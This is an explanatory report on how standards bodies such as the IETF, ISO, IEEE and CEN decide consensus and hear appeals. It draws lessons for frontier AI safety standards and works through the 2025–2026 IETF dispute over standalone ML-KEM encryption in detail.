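# How consensus standards bodies handle dissent, and what that means for AI safety standards

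## What consensus standards bodies are and who writes AI safety standards

Consensus standards bodies are organisations that write technical specifications by agreement among the people and companies that will use them. Their standards define the protocols that carry internet traffic, the dimensions of shipping containers and the tests that manufacturers run on medical devices before sale. Participants often compete with one another and seldom agree on everything, so each body has rules for deciding how much agreement is enough, hearing objections and limiting the influence of large companies. Governments and AI companies now want such bodies to write safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

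### What a standard is and how it gains force

The usual definition of a standard comes from a joint guide of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013) reproduces this definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A company's internal rulebook meets neither condition. A statute does not require consensus, since a legislature needs only a majority to pass it.

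Most standards are voluntary, meaning that nobody breaks the law by ignoring them. Companies often follow them because their products would not sell otherwise, as with a laptop that cannot join a Wi-Fi network. A buyer can also write a standard into a contract, so that departing from it becomes a breach.

Courts use standards as evidence. In an American negligence suit, a company's failure to follow an accepted standard helps the plaintiff show carelessness, while compliance helps the defence but does not settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable even though the trade had no general custom of supplying radios, because a whole trade can lag behind what prudence requires.

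Governments also give standards force. In Circular A-119, revised in 2016, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs federal agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to standards written only for government when buying or regulating. An agency may make an exception if using the consensus standard would be unlawful or impractical, but it must report its reasons. A regulator can also cite a standard in a rule, which makes the cited text binding. The European Union takes a softer approach with harmonised standards. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the law that the standard supports.

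OMB explains that the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government whose rule is stricter than a weak international standard could therefore have to defend that rule. The agreement covers products and not services, so it is uncertain whether it applies to an AI model that customers use through the internet.

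### The bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the core protocols of the internet. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join a mailing list and argue. Participants speak as individuals, though their employers usually pay for their time.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes specifications for the web, including the main guidelines for making it accessible to disabled users. Its members are organisations, which pay dues and send representatives to the working groups that draft the specifications.

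The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards arm produced the Wi-Fi specifications. It has also published standards on ethics in system design. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper on government AI testing bodies, counts the IEEE among the established bodies in AI but notes that its participants come disproportionately from the United States.

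ISO and IEC are private organisations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies. ISO's handbook *My ISO job* (2020) gives the voting principle as "one country, one vote". Members of both organisations set the agenda by proposing and approving projects. The two organisations share a committee for information technology.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the US member of ISO. It accredits other organisations to develop American National Standards and audits whether they follow its procedural requirements, but it does not write standards itself.

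CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their members are also national bodies, and each must adopt a finished European standard and withdraw national standards that conflict with it. CEN and CENELEC write most harmonised standards, at the request of the European Commission.

### The path of a draft

Suppose a national body wants an ISO standard for testing whether an AI model deceives its operators. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026, 21st edition) set the rules for developing it, and ISO's handbook divides the process into six stages.

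At the proposal stage, committee members vote on whether to take up the work. Opponents can stop the project most easily here, by voting no or declining to supply experts. If the proposal passes, a working group writes successive working drafts in the preparatory stage. Dissenters at this point argue and propose rival text, and outsiders see little of this.

National bodies become involved at the committee stage, when they receive a committee draft, comment on it and sometimes vote. The committee can circulate further drafts until it reaches consensus on the technical content. This stage is optional, and a committee can skip it to save time, which removes one opportunity to object. In the enquiry stage, the text becomes a Draft International Standard and goes to every national member of ISO, including those with no seat on the committee. A member that votes no gives its technical reasons,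 and the committee has to deal with them.

The approval stage is a yes-or-no vote on a final draft, too late for technical changes. The standard is then published. A national body that thinks the committee broke the rules can appeal, and an objector who lost can try again when the standard is reviewed, typically after five years. The IETF and W3C follow different routes to publication, but the IETF also has a last call, a fixed period for final objections before a draft moves forward.

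Developing a standard often takes 18 to 36 months, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in that time. The long process also makes dissent expensive. The report notes that civil-society groups, small companies and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part, so nobody may be there to raise an objection that the rules permit.

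### Consensus and the criteria for a consensus body

WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a vocabulary for American delegates to ISO, gives ISO's definition of consensus as general agreement, with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process for reaching it must try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but the agreement need not be unanimous. Someone therefore has to decide whether an objection is substantial, whether the objector has sustained it, and whether that objector belongs to an important part of the interests concerned. Committee chairs make most of these judgements, with voting thresholds as a partial check.

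OMB has a looser definition of consensus, which is general agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity", with objections considered through fair and open processes. This matters when a large minority objects, because sustained opposition from an important interest is evidence against consensus under the ISO wording, while a body using OMB's has a better case for overriding that opposition once it has heard it fairly.

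Circular A-119 requires a consensus standards body to have four attributes besides consensus: openness to interested parties, balance (broad involvement, with no single interest dominating), due process and an appeals process. Due process includes adequate notice, time to prepare objections, access to the objections of others and an impartial way of resolving conflicts. OMB had proposed "full access" to other participants' views, but narrowed this after commenters complained of the burden, keeping what it thought necessary for an adequate record in disputes and appeals. The appeals requirement covers only procedure, so an objector who had a fair hearing and lost on technical grounds has no claim under it.

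In 2000, a WTO committee agreed six principles for developing international standards: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; relevance and effectiveness; coherence; and attention to the needs of developing countries. Weiss (2016) concludes that a standard is international because of the process behind it, not the name of the body that wrote it. In principle, a new AI organisation could therefore qualify as an international standards body alongside ISO, and an established organisation could fail to qualify if its process didn't follow the principles.

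These lists have legal consequences. Contreras (2019) describes a lawsuit by NSS Labs, a company that tested security software, against the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). The defendants invoked a 2004 US statute that prevents courts from condemning standards developers' agreements under antitrust law without weighing their effects. The Department of Justice opposed dismissal because the statute covers only bodies with openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus, and whether AMTSO had them was a question of fact. AI companies that write safety rules together have the same legal reason to adopt these procedures.

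Most bodies have adopted these criteria in some form, but Contreras (2019), in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, observes that the criteria have no generally accepted definition and that bodies apply them differently.

### Interoperability, safety and two ways to fail

Much of the experience behind these procedures, above all at the IETF and W3C, comes from interoperability standards, which let products from different makers work together. Each maker gains by following such a standard as long as the others do, and a maker that departs from it mostly hurts itself. A safety standard, by contrast, imposes a cost to prevent harm, much of which would fall on other people. Suppose a pre-release test costs a developer $10 million and prevents $200 million of expected damage to outsiders. The developer still saves money by skipping the test, and does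 best if its rivals run theirs.

Engineers who object to a protocol therefore usually share the majority's goal but want to reach it another way. A company that objects to a safety requirement may have found a real flaw, or may just want to spend less, and a committee that needs its agreement has to bargain over the level of protection. There are exceptions, since interoperability committees fight bitterly over patents and a security hole in a protocol harms outsiders too. Still, ANSI's rules have long reflected the difference between safety and other standards. Its historical balance criteria limit any one interest's share of a committee more tightly for safety-related standards (ANSI, 2021).

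A safety standard can fail through capture, which happens when the parties that the rules are supposed to bind control how the rules are made. For example, leading developers who control a committee could require a testing laboratory that only they can afford. Such a standard might be quite strict, which would keep smaller rivals out.

A standard can also be toothless, meaning that the companies it covers can meet it without changing what they do, or ignore it without consequence. Even a perfectly balanced committee could produce such a standard if it settled a long dispute by requiring developers to "consider" catastrophic risks, which they all say they already do.

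The White House accord of September 2026 comes close to the second half of that definition, though it is a set of pledges and not a standard. Six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the announcement included no enforcement mechanism. In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. The companies may well do serious work under the accord, but the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

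The five American attributes guard mainly against capture. None of them concerns how strict a standard must be, so a body could satisfy all five and still publish a weak one. In Circular A-119, OMB tells an agency that adopts a standard to consider how much protection it provides and whether the agency can enforce it, but nobody has that duty if no agency adopts the standard.

### Who writes AI safety standards in late 2026

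Five places matter most:

- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, has published standards on terminology, risk management and management systems, mostly for AI in general.
- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes the European standards that support the EU's AI Act.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models and works on methods of measurement; it is a government office and not a consensus body.
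- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded to work on safety practices for frontier models.
- The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch by early 2027, without government oversight, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports.

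Congress could change the American part of this list. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three pending proposals for a new regulator in the Commerce Department. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would have the government itself set the safety standards that models must meet, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

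In the meantime, the most detailed rules for frontier models are those companies write for themselves. A company safety framework, often called a frontier safety framework, names the dangers the company will test for, sets capability thresholds and lists the precautions the company will take when a model crosses one. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management, including ISO 31000 and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894.

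The frameworks contained specific triggers for testing, and some provided for incident reports and outside stress tests, which general risk standards rarely cover. But the companies often did not define risk, explain why they had set a threshold where they did, or show how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. The general standards require an organisation to justify its risk criteria, and they separate the managers who are accountable for risk from the bodies that oversee them, but they are abstract, and their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two in future standards for frontier AI.

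Company frameworks and formal standards differ at least as much in procedure. A company writes its own framework and can revise it alone. Several companies consult outside experts, but a critic whose advice is rejected has no right to a reasoned answer or an appeal. A formal standards process would give critics those rights, but it would also let competitors and other interested parties bargain over the text.

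California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, already requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. This duty adds little if those standards require little. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a report by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, the planned Authority would specify, among other tasks, how the laboratories are to carry out the safety commitments they have already made voluntarily. The report also describes a worry within the industry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry and leave developers of open models with little part in writing the rules.

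## How a chair decides that a group has reached consensus

At the IETF, the chair of a working group judges, without a vote, whether an objection still prevents consensus. Other standards bodies hold a vote and compare the result with a threshold. The difference matters most when a sizeable minority keeps objecting, as happened in a dispute over web encryption that began in April 2025.

### Rough consensus and the hum

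In a 1992 talk, Dave Clark gave the IETF its unofficial creed, which rejects "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of rough consensus and running code, meaning working implementations of a design. RFC 2418, a 1998 document in the IETF's Requests for Comments series, sets out the formal rules for working groups. A chair can find rough consensus by ballot, humming or any other means the group accepts. Agreement by 51% of the group is too little and 99% is more than enough, but chairs have to judge anything in between for themselves.

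Resnick (2014) argues in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that no percentage can establish consensus. The document, RFC 7282, is informational, meaning it describes principles and does not change the procedure, so a chair who counts heads can still claim to be following the older rules.

The IETF avoids voting partly because it could not run a fair vote. It has no members, so nobody can say who would be entitled to vote, and a company could sign a hundred employees up to a mailing list overnight. Resnick also says that voting has led to gamed results, bad bargains and worse designs, though he gives no data for this.

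To gauge opinion at a meeting, a chair asks the supporters of each option to hum, then uses the result to decide where to begin the discussion. Suppose a few people hum loudly for design A and many hum faintly for design B. Some of A's supporters may see a serious fault in B, while B's supporters may have no strong objection to A, so the chair might start by asking what is wrong with A. A show of hands would give the same information and also identify the objectors, but it encourages people to think that the count decides the matter.

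Hums can mislead because some people hum louder than others, and because a question that invites support gets more hums if the chair asks it first. A chair who calls for a hum late in a debate should therefore name the outstanding objection, say how the group has answered it, and invite anyone with a different objection to speak. The group makes its final decisions on the mailing list, not by humming.

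### Answering an objection without accepting it

A chair looking for consensus should ask who cannot live with a proposal, and why, because asking whether everyone is happy with it mostly brings out preferences. The group can then accommodate an objection by changing the draft, or address it by considering it properly and explaining why the draft should stay as it is. Under rough consensus, the group must address every objection but need not accommodate it.

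Suppose an engineer complains that protocol X is a clumsy hack and that protocol Y would be cleaner. The others agree, but they already have a lot of working code similar to X and think an untested design is riskier. If the chair believes the group has truly considered the objection and that X still meets the technical requirements, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the engineer still objects. The engineer should get a reasoned explanation and can appeal.

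Resnick holds that a group still has to answer a serious objection even if the person who raised it has given up arguing or left the mailing list. He also rules out horse-trading, in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal, because the draft then contains two faults that nobody has dealt with.

The number of supporters can therefore matter very little. In one of Resnick's examples, a few participants warn that a protocol will congest the network because it has no way to slow down. A hundred people then write that the document is ready, but the group still has no consensus because nobody has answered the warning.

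In his most contentious example, by contrast, five experts in a small group choose a well-tested algorithm after explaining to a sixth why his more elegant one isn't worth the risk. The sixth recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues from his company, who all write in to support him. The chair asks each of them for new information, and none has any. The chair can then find rough consensus for the five experts' choice, because the group has already answered the only argument raised. The same would hold, in principle, if the hundred were competent engineers who only repeated that argument.

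This protects a group against packing only if the chair can tell an informed objection from a repeated one, and does so honestly. Resnick admits that this distinction is probably the hardest call a chair can make, and that an appeals body would find it incredibly difficult to review. A chair with the power to discount a sales department that packs the group could also use it against inconvenient critics, so the chair's explanation matters a great deal.

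### The same group under a numerical rule

In a hypothetical group, 30 people favour a draft and 10 oppose it. The opponents object that the draft is too expensive to implement, that one definition is ambiguous, and that one feature opens a security hole. The group has answered the first two objections, but nobody has replied about the security hole.

At the IEEE, people who have signed up as a ballot group vote on the draft. A long-standing rule requires at least 75% of the group to return a ballot and at least 75% of the yes and no votes to be yes. If 30 people vote yes and 10 vote no, exactly 75% have approved, so the draft passes if the group has no more than 53 members. In a group of 60, only two-thirds would have voted and the ballot would fail. The committee must also respond to comments from people who voted no and send unresolved ones to the voters again so that they can reconsider.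 If the objectors had pointed out a security hole, the committee would have to reply, but the voters could approve the draft even if the objectors found the reply worthless.

At ISO, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If all 40 voters are participating members, a draft with 10 votes against it passes, but one with 11 fails. ISO doesn't count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical reasons. The committee has to deal with an objection raised at the enquiry stage, such as one about a security hole, but an objection that a national body first raises in the final vote generally waits for the next revision.

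CEN and CENELEC have fewer than 40 national members and weight their votes in the final ballot, so Germany's vote counts for much more than Malta's. A draft supported by three-quarters of the members could still fail if the opponents included most of the largest countries, but not if they were all small.

| Body | Result of a 30–10 split | Effect of the unanswered objection |
|---|---|---|
| IETF, on RFC 7282's principles | No result from the count alone | Blocks consensus until the group answers it |
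| IEEE | Passes, just, if enough voters return ballots | Requires a response, which need not satisfy the objectors |
| ISO | Passes, just | Requires attention at enquiry, but cannot stop a successful final vote |
| CEN and CENELEC | Depends on which countries oppose | Matters only if it changes national votes |

Anyone with the list of votes can check the result at the IEEE, ISO or CEN, but a standard with the security hole could still pass under all three bodies' rules. The IETF's method should prevent that, as long as the chair recognises that nobody has answered the objection. If the chair thinks somebody has answered it, outsiders need to see the reasoning to tell whether the chair is right.

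### Hybrid and standalone encryption

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts most web traffic. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first agree on a secret key. They have usually done this with elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists, so engineers want a replacement well before then.

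The leading replacement is ML-KEM, whose security depends on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised it in August 2024 after a long public competition. A hybrid key exchange combines the results of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. A standalone exchange uses only ML-KEM. If someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM in 2035, attackers could use it to read recorded standalone sessions, but they would still have to break the elliptic-curve method to read hybrid ones.

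The extra protection adds little data: in the most common hybrid, the client sends 1,216 bytes of key material, compared with 1,184 for ML-KEM alone. *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange*, a technical draft from June 2026, describes moving from the hybrid to ML-KEM alone as a loss of security unless a quantum computer can already break all elliptic-curve keys. It allows for one exception, a software bug that appears only when the two methods run together, but reports no evidence of such a bug.

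The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who coined the term "post-quantum cryptography" in 2003, became the standalone draft's most persistent opponent. His *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026) gives the example of SIKE, another candidate to replace elliptic curves. Internet companies tried SIKE on tens of millions of real connections, and researchers later broke it, in one attack within 11 seconds. Because the trial had used a hybrid, elliptic curves still protected users against ordinary computers. He also calculates that 48% of the 69 first-round entries in NIST's competition have since been broken. This shows how often experts' confidence in new schemes has been misplaced, though it isn't an estimate of ML-KEM's own chance of failure, since ML-KEM has survived far more scrutiny than most of those entries.

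Supporters of standalone ML-KEM had practical reasons. Some buyers follow rules that call for ML-KEM by itself, such as the US National Security Agency's CNSA 2.0 requirements for sensitive government systems. A single method is also simpler to maintain. John Mattsson of Ericsson pointed to old network equipment that drops a connection if its opening message does not fit into one packet. The smallest version of ML-KEM, at 800 bytes, fits. A hybrid of that version would have needed only 832 bytes, and Mattsson wrote that he would have argued harder for one if he had seen the problem in time. By late 2025 a major software library had shipped without this hybrid, so part of the case for standalone ML-KEM came from the earlier lack of a small hybrid.

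### Adoption and the 67 responses

On 1 April 2025 the chairs of the TLS working group asked whether the group should adopt a draft specifying standalone ML-KEM. Adoption makes a draft the group's own project but is not a decision to publish it. One of the three chairs, Deirdre Connolly, was the draft's author and stood aside, so Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner judged the answers. On 15 April Turner announced that the group appeared to have consensus.

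Bernstein objected the same day that the draft had no elliptic-curve backup, that it gave no engineering reason for leaving one out, and that if the group accepted this option, it would have no principle for refusing ones that other governments preferred. Turner's announcement had not said how the chairs dealt with these points. Adrian (2025), who supported the draft, cited its running code in *Re: WG Adoption Call* and asked whether Bernstein was demanding a veto. Another participant, signing as Rob, thought all three points were fair and wanted an answer to each, even if the group disagreed with them.

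Paul Wouters, the IETF area director who supervised the working group at the time, defended the chairs by saying there had been 67 responses, with a vast majority in favour and a few dissenters. Thomas Bellebaum, a participant, counted 22 people in the thread for adoption and 7 against, and Bernstein contrasted this tally with Wouters's description. Wouters later named 23 supporters, 6 opponents and one person in between. Sixty-seven is more than twice the number of people in either tally, so he had probably been counting messages.

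Bernstein's own count was 20 in favour, 2 more in favour with conditions, and 7 against. All three counts put support at about three-quarters. The participants could reproduce the numbers fairly easily from the public archive and disagreed little about them. Bernstein wanted to know why the chairs thought three-quarters was enough and how the group had answered the objections of the remaining quarter.

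Wouters answered some of this at the time. He wrote that nobody had shown a flaw in ML-KEM, that hybrids added complexity, and that anyone who preferred a hybrid could use one. He dismissed the demand for an engineering justification as a condition Bernstein had made up. It was apparently also Wouters who insisted, in another message from the same exchange, that anyone reading the thread could verify the consensus. Adoption was unremarkable by the IETF's usual habits, but it fell short of Resnick's test. A reader of the thread could see that most people were in favour, but not why the chairs considered each objection answered.

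### Seven months of complaints

An IETF complaint goes first to the chairs, then to the area director, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the area directors, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). Bernstein began this process in April. The chairs stood by their decision, and in June he sent the area directors a longer complaint.

Wouters declined to process Bernstein's complaint for two reasons. Bernstein's email account filtered incoming mail and could ask a sender to agree to a possible payment of $250. The complaint also rejected rights that the IETF claims over submissions, including the right to make modified versions.

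Bernstein appealed to the IESG in August. Wouters and the other security area director did not take part in the IESG's response to *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), dated 1 October. The IESG agreed with Bernstein that the email filter was not a valid ground for refusal. But it agreed with Wouters about the rights, denied the appeal, and declined to examine whether the chairs had been right about consensus. Bernstein had 14 days to file again.

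Bernstein removed the offending paragraph and filed a new complaint on 6 October. Wouters refused it the next day, citing format rules in an IESG statement dated 1 October. By Bernstein's account, nobody had announced that statement before he filed. He revised the complaint, was refused again, and went back to the IESG on 15 October.

The IESG (2025) answered on 31 October. It would not reopen the procedural arguments, but it recognised that whether the chairs had properly found rough consensus to adopt the draft was still an open question. It asked the responsible area director, Wouters, to investigate, although he had recused himself from the IESG's decision and had been defending the chairs since April.

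He reported the following day that they were right. His report gave the tally by name and went through the arguments one at a time. He conceded that supporters had not justified wanting the draft very well, which he called typical, but said many buyers around the world relied on NIST's standards. He agreed that hybrids added some design and maintenance work, and said an RFC would let the IETF attach warnings to an option that software already supported. He thought the objectors' case rested mainly on opinions about risk and trust that others did not share.

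This came much closer to the explanation Resnick asks for, but it arrived more than six months after the decision, from someone who had already taken a side. Bernstein complained that it defined neither consensus nor rough consensus and did not respond to his complaint point by point. He also accused the IETF of switching between the two terms, since RFC 2418 lets working groups decide by rough consensus while published RFCs are labeled as the consensus of the whole IETF community. The ambiguity is real, because a reader outside the IETF who sees "consensus" on a document may not realize that a quarter of those who spoke opposed it.

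His January 2026 complaint to the IESG again asked for a formal correction and the reversal of the adoption. The appeals to the IAB did not stop the draft either. The IAB answered one in January 2026 and denied the most recent on 30 June.

### The NSA and conduct on the list

Besides objecting to the procedure, Bernstein accused the NSA of trying to buy the IETF's endorsement of weakened cryptography, and IETF managers of helping by issuing fake claims of consensus. He could point to documents, published by journalists in 2013, that described a large NSA budget for making commercial products exploitable, including a goal of influencing standards for public-key cryptography. The agency had also pushed Dual EC, a random number generator with a back door, into official standards. Bernstein noted that one NSA programme for protecting sensitive data requires two independent layers of encryption.

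None of this shows that ML-KEM is weak. Wouters argued that cryptographers from many countries had competed and attacked one another's designs in public before NIST chose it, a very different origin from Dual EC's. NSA buying rules can also create commercial demand without any sabotage, because vendors that want to sell to the American government need to support what it asks for. The history is a good reason to keep a second layer of protection, but a weaker reason to think that the supporters were acting in bad faith.

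The chairs and Wouters complained of Bernstein's conduct. Wouters told him in April 2025 that he was free to dissent but not to make up accusations against people or the process. On 17 October the chairs announced that they would moderate Bernstein's postings for 30 days for disruptive behaviour. They imposed a similar measure in November, citing the IESG's position on his copyright notices. Other participants were also tired of the dispute, and one supporter later said he wanted the draft published partly to end the drain on the group's time.

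Bernstein described his 30-day moderation as censorship. It began while his appeal was pending and overlapped with the start of the group's next request for objections, which looks bad because he was the leading objector. But his objection to publication reached the list during that period, as did objections from at least seven other people. A working group needs some way to restrain a participant who floods its list or accuses colleagues of corruption. The moderation would be easier to trust if someone other than the chairs whose decision he was contesting had imposed it.

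### Three last calls

The chairs opened the first working group last call on 5 November 2025, asking whether to publish the draft as an RFC. A month later, Salowey (2025), in *Re: WG Last Call*, announced that there was no consensus to publish it as it stood. The largest group of participants wanted to publish the text unchanged, a significant number wanted changes, and a "small, but vocal" number did not want it published at all. They disagreed mainly about what the document should say about its security compared with hybrids. The chairs asked the author to add text on the reasons to prefer a hybrid and promised another last call.

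Here the method worked much as Resnick intends. A substantial group had a problem that revising the draft might fix, so the most popular option did not win. However, Salowey gave no figures in the summary and did not say what the chairs would do about people who objected to any standalone version, since no warning in the text could satisfy them.

The second last call, on 12 February 2026, exposed that problem. The chairs said it was mainly about the new text and asked people who had wanted that text whether they were now satisfied. In *Complaint regarding recent TLS chair actions*, Bernstein (2026) objected that the revised draft ignored most of the earlier objections. He thought it unfair to make opponents repeat themselves or risk the chairs treating their silence as approval. He had a good argument, because under RFC 7282 an unanswered objection counts even if its author doesn't repeat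 it.

Wouters made matters worse on 20 February by telling the group that the earlier last call had passed on condition that the author add clarifying text, so the new one concerned only that text. But Salowey had written in December that there was no consensus to publish the document as is, and that the chairs would hold another last call to see whether there was. An observer could no longer tell from the officials' messages whether the group had already agreed to publish some version of the draft.

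When the draft went to last call a second time, Bernstein counted 22 participants against publication and 21 in favour. He judged that about 20 of the opponents had fundamental objections that small edits could not resolve. The chairs published no tally. In March they listed the issues for the author to address: key reuse, the text on preferring hybrids, and whether to explain the motivation for the draft. They planned a narrower check on the changes afterwards.

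In June the chairs changed course and asked, in *WG Last Call* (2026), whether the working group should publish a document specifying standalone ML-KEM at all. If there was rough consensus to publish, they would refine the draft and publish it; otherwise the group would stop discussing it. This corrected the worst fault of the February call, which had made opponents fit their objections into a discussion of new wording.

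It also drew attention from outside. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Lee (2026) told readers of a separate cryptography mailing list that "the vote" would close on 8 July and set out arguments against the draft. Another writer replied that an IETF last call isn't exactly a vote. Resnick's hundred recruits were hypothetical, but the chairs now had a good reason to ask who was behind each message and whether it added anything. The chairs had also looked beyond the regular participants for evidence, citing statements from the standards groups O-RAN, IEEE 802.11 and 3GPP, which wanted a stable reference for their own work.

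### Roughly seven in ten

Salowey declared rough consensus on 19 July 2026. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that supporters outnumbered opponents among respondents, but Salowey acknowledged that a majority was not enough by itself. The chairs had also looked at a smaller group of people who had taken part before or had demonstrated expertise, and put support within it at "roughly 7/10".

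Muhammad Usama Sardar, who had pressed for more formal analysis, wrote that the latest draft resolved his technical objections, but he took no position on publication. Nadim Kobeissi still opposed publication because a standalone exchange gives up the guarantee that a session stays secure as long as either component remains unbroken. The draft acknowledged that hybrids offer this guarantee and advised implementers to weigh the choice. A chair following RFC 7282 could fairly conclude that this addressed the objection without accommodating it, provided the group had decided the trade-off was worthwhile and someone had explained why.

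Tanja Lange, another cryptographer, wrote two days before the deadline that nobody had addressed any of her concerns. One was that users would read publication as an IETF endorsement. The draft would be an informational RFC, and the official registry would mark its options "N" for recommended, meaning the IETF has made no statement on their suitability. Supporters thought this label, alongside a hybrid marked as recommended, made the group's preference clear enough. After the decision, the chairs had the definition of "N" added to the draft.

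A supporter from Canada's cyber security agency had already given Lange some evidence by writing on the list that the agency planned to include standalone ML-KEM in its guidance. The agency may have reached its own view of the risk rather than misread the label, but its plan makes it harder to argue that publication is only documentation and has no effect on what people deploy.

Within hours of Salowey's announcement, Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and how the chairs had weighed the responses. She had opposed publication in February, but a supporter could have asked the same thing. Salowey replied on 20 July that the emails were public and that no specific threshold defined rough consensus. He wrote that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis".

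Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the group reached a defensible answer, because vendors already support the standalone options and an RFC with frank warnings may be better than instructions scattered across product manuals. But Ivezic also thinks the chairs handled the count badly. Once they had cited a fraction, they should have explained who was in the minority and why they considered each main objection answered.

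The IESG opened the draft to comments from the whole IETF from 30 July until 13 August in its *Last Call* (2026), and planned to decide within a few weeks. Melnikov marked it as ready on behalf of the IETF's security reviewers in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*. It is unclear whether the IESG has since approved it. The hybrid version, Kwiatkowski and Stebila's *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (2026), came out that August as a full standards-track document.

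The IESG announced in *Document Action* that it had approved a similar draft on standalone post-quantum signatures, but that is weak evidence about this draft. Signatures prove a server's identity at the moment of connection, so breaking the signature scheme later would not expose recorded conversations.

### What outsiders could not check

Different people can read the public mailing list and get nearly the same totals, as the April 2025 tallies show. But outsiders cannot repeat the selection of the smaller group, because they don't know what counted as expertise, who was included, or whether the chairs treated a government employee, a vendor's engineer and an academic cryptographer alike.

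Support seems to have risen considerably, from 49% in February by Bernstein's count to about 70% in July by the chairs'. Some people may have changed their minds after the edits, and the clearer question may have prompted supporters who had stayed silent to respond. The chairs may also have excluded many opponents as newcomers, perhaps rightly, given the outside publicity. The published fraction is consistent with all three explanations, so it doesn't show whether the group had really come closer to agreement.

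If the three in ten who did not support the draft opposed it, it would also have failed at the IEEE, which requires 75% approval, and at ISO, which allows no more than a quarter of votes against. The IETF doesn't use those thresholds, and a chair can properly go ahead with less support if the group has answered the objections. But with support at this level, the case for consensus depends mostly on those answers, and the chairs did not publish their assessment of them.

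The chairs may have had sensible reasons not to publish a list of experts or a score. The list would have insulted some participants and prompted more complaints in a dispute that had already lasted 15 months. Judging consensus also involves an overall impression that a spreadsheet can't fully capture, and Resnick's warnings about head counts would support a chair who refused to publish a score. But those warnings apply equally to the fraction the chairs did announce.

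The chairs could have explained their decision briefly, and it would have been enough to state their test for whom to count, give the totals with and without that test, and set out each main objection beside the answer they found sufficient. Naming participants would hardly have been new, because Wouters had listed every supporter and opponent of adoption in November 2025. Without such an explanation, anyone reviewing the July decision has to read the whole archive and judge consensus again, and if the reviewer disagrees with the chairs, nobody can tell at which step their reasoning differs.

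## How an overruled objector can appeal

When a chair declares consensus over an objection, the objector can ask a higher level of the organisation to review the decision. How much that helps depends on who hears the appeal and what they are allowed to reconsider.

### The IETF's levels of appeal

Section 6.5 of RFC 2026, the IETF's 1996 rulebook for making standards, lets anyone dispute a working group's decision, including people outside the group. The objector can argue that the group did not adequately consider their views, or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to endanger its work, and the appeal process is the same for both.

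A complaint goes from the chairs to the area director, then to the IESG and finally to the IAB, as in the ML-KEM dispute. RFC 2026 makes the IAB's decision final, both on whether the group followed the procedures and on technical merit.

People can also appeal an action by the IESG, such as approving a document. They raise it with the IESG's chair, then the full IESG, then the IAB, which can annul the decision and restore the previous situation. The IAB may recommend what to do next but may not make decisions reserved for the IESG. Someone who wins such an appeal therefore gets a new decision from the IESG, which could reach the same result by a better process.

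An objector who claims that the rules themselves fail to protect people's rights can appeal to the trustees of the Internet Society, the nonprofit that supports the IETF. Resnick (2006) argued that the IESG and IAB should refuse to consider such an appeal and leave the appellant to take it directly to the trustees. The trustees therefore cannot help an objector who has lost before the IAB and still thinks the chair misjudged the group's consensus.

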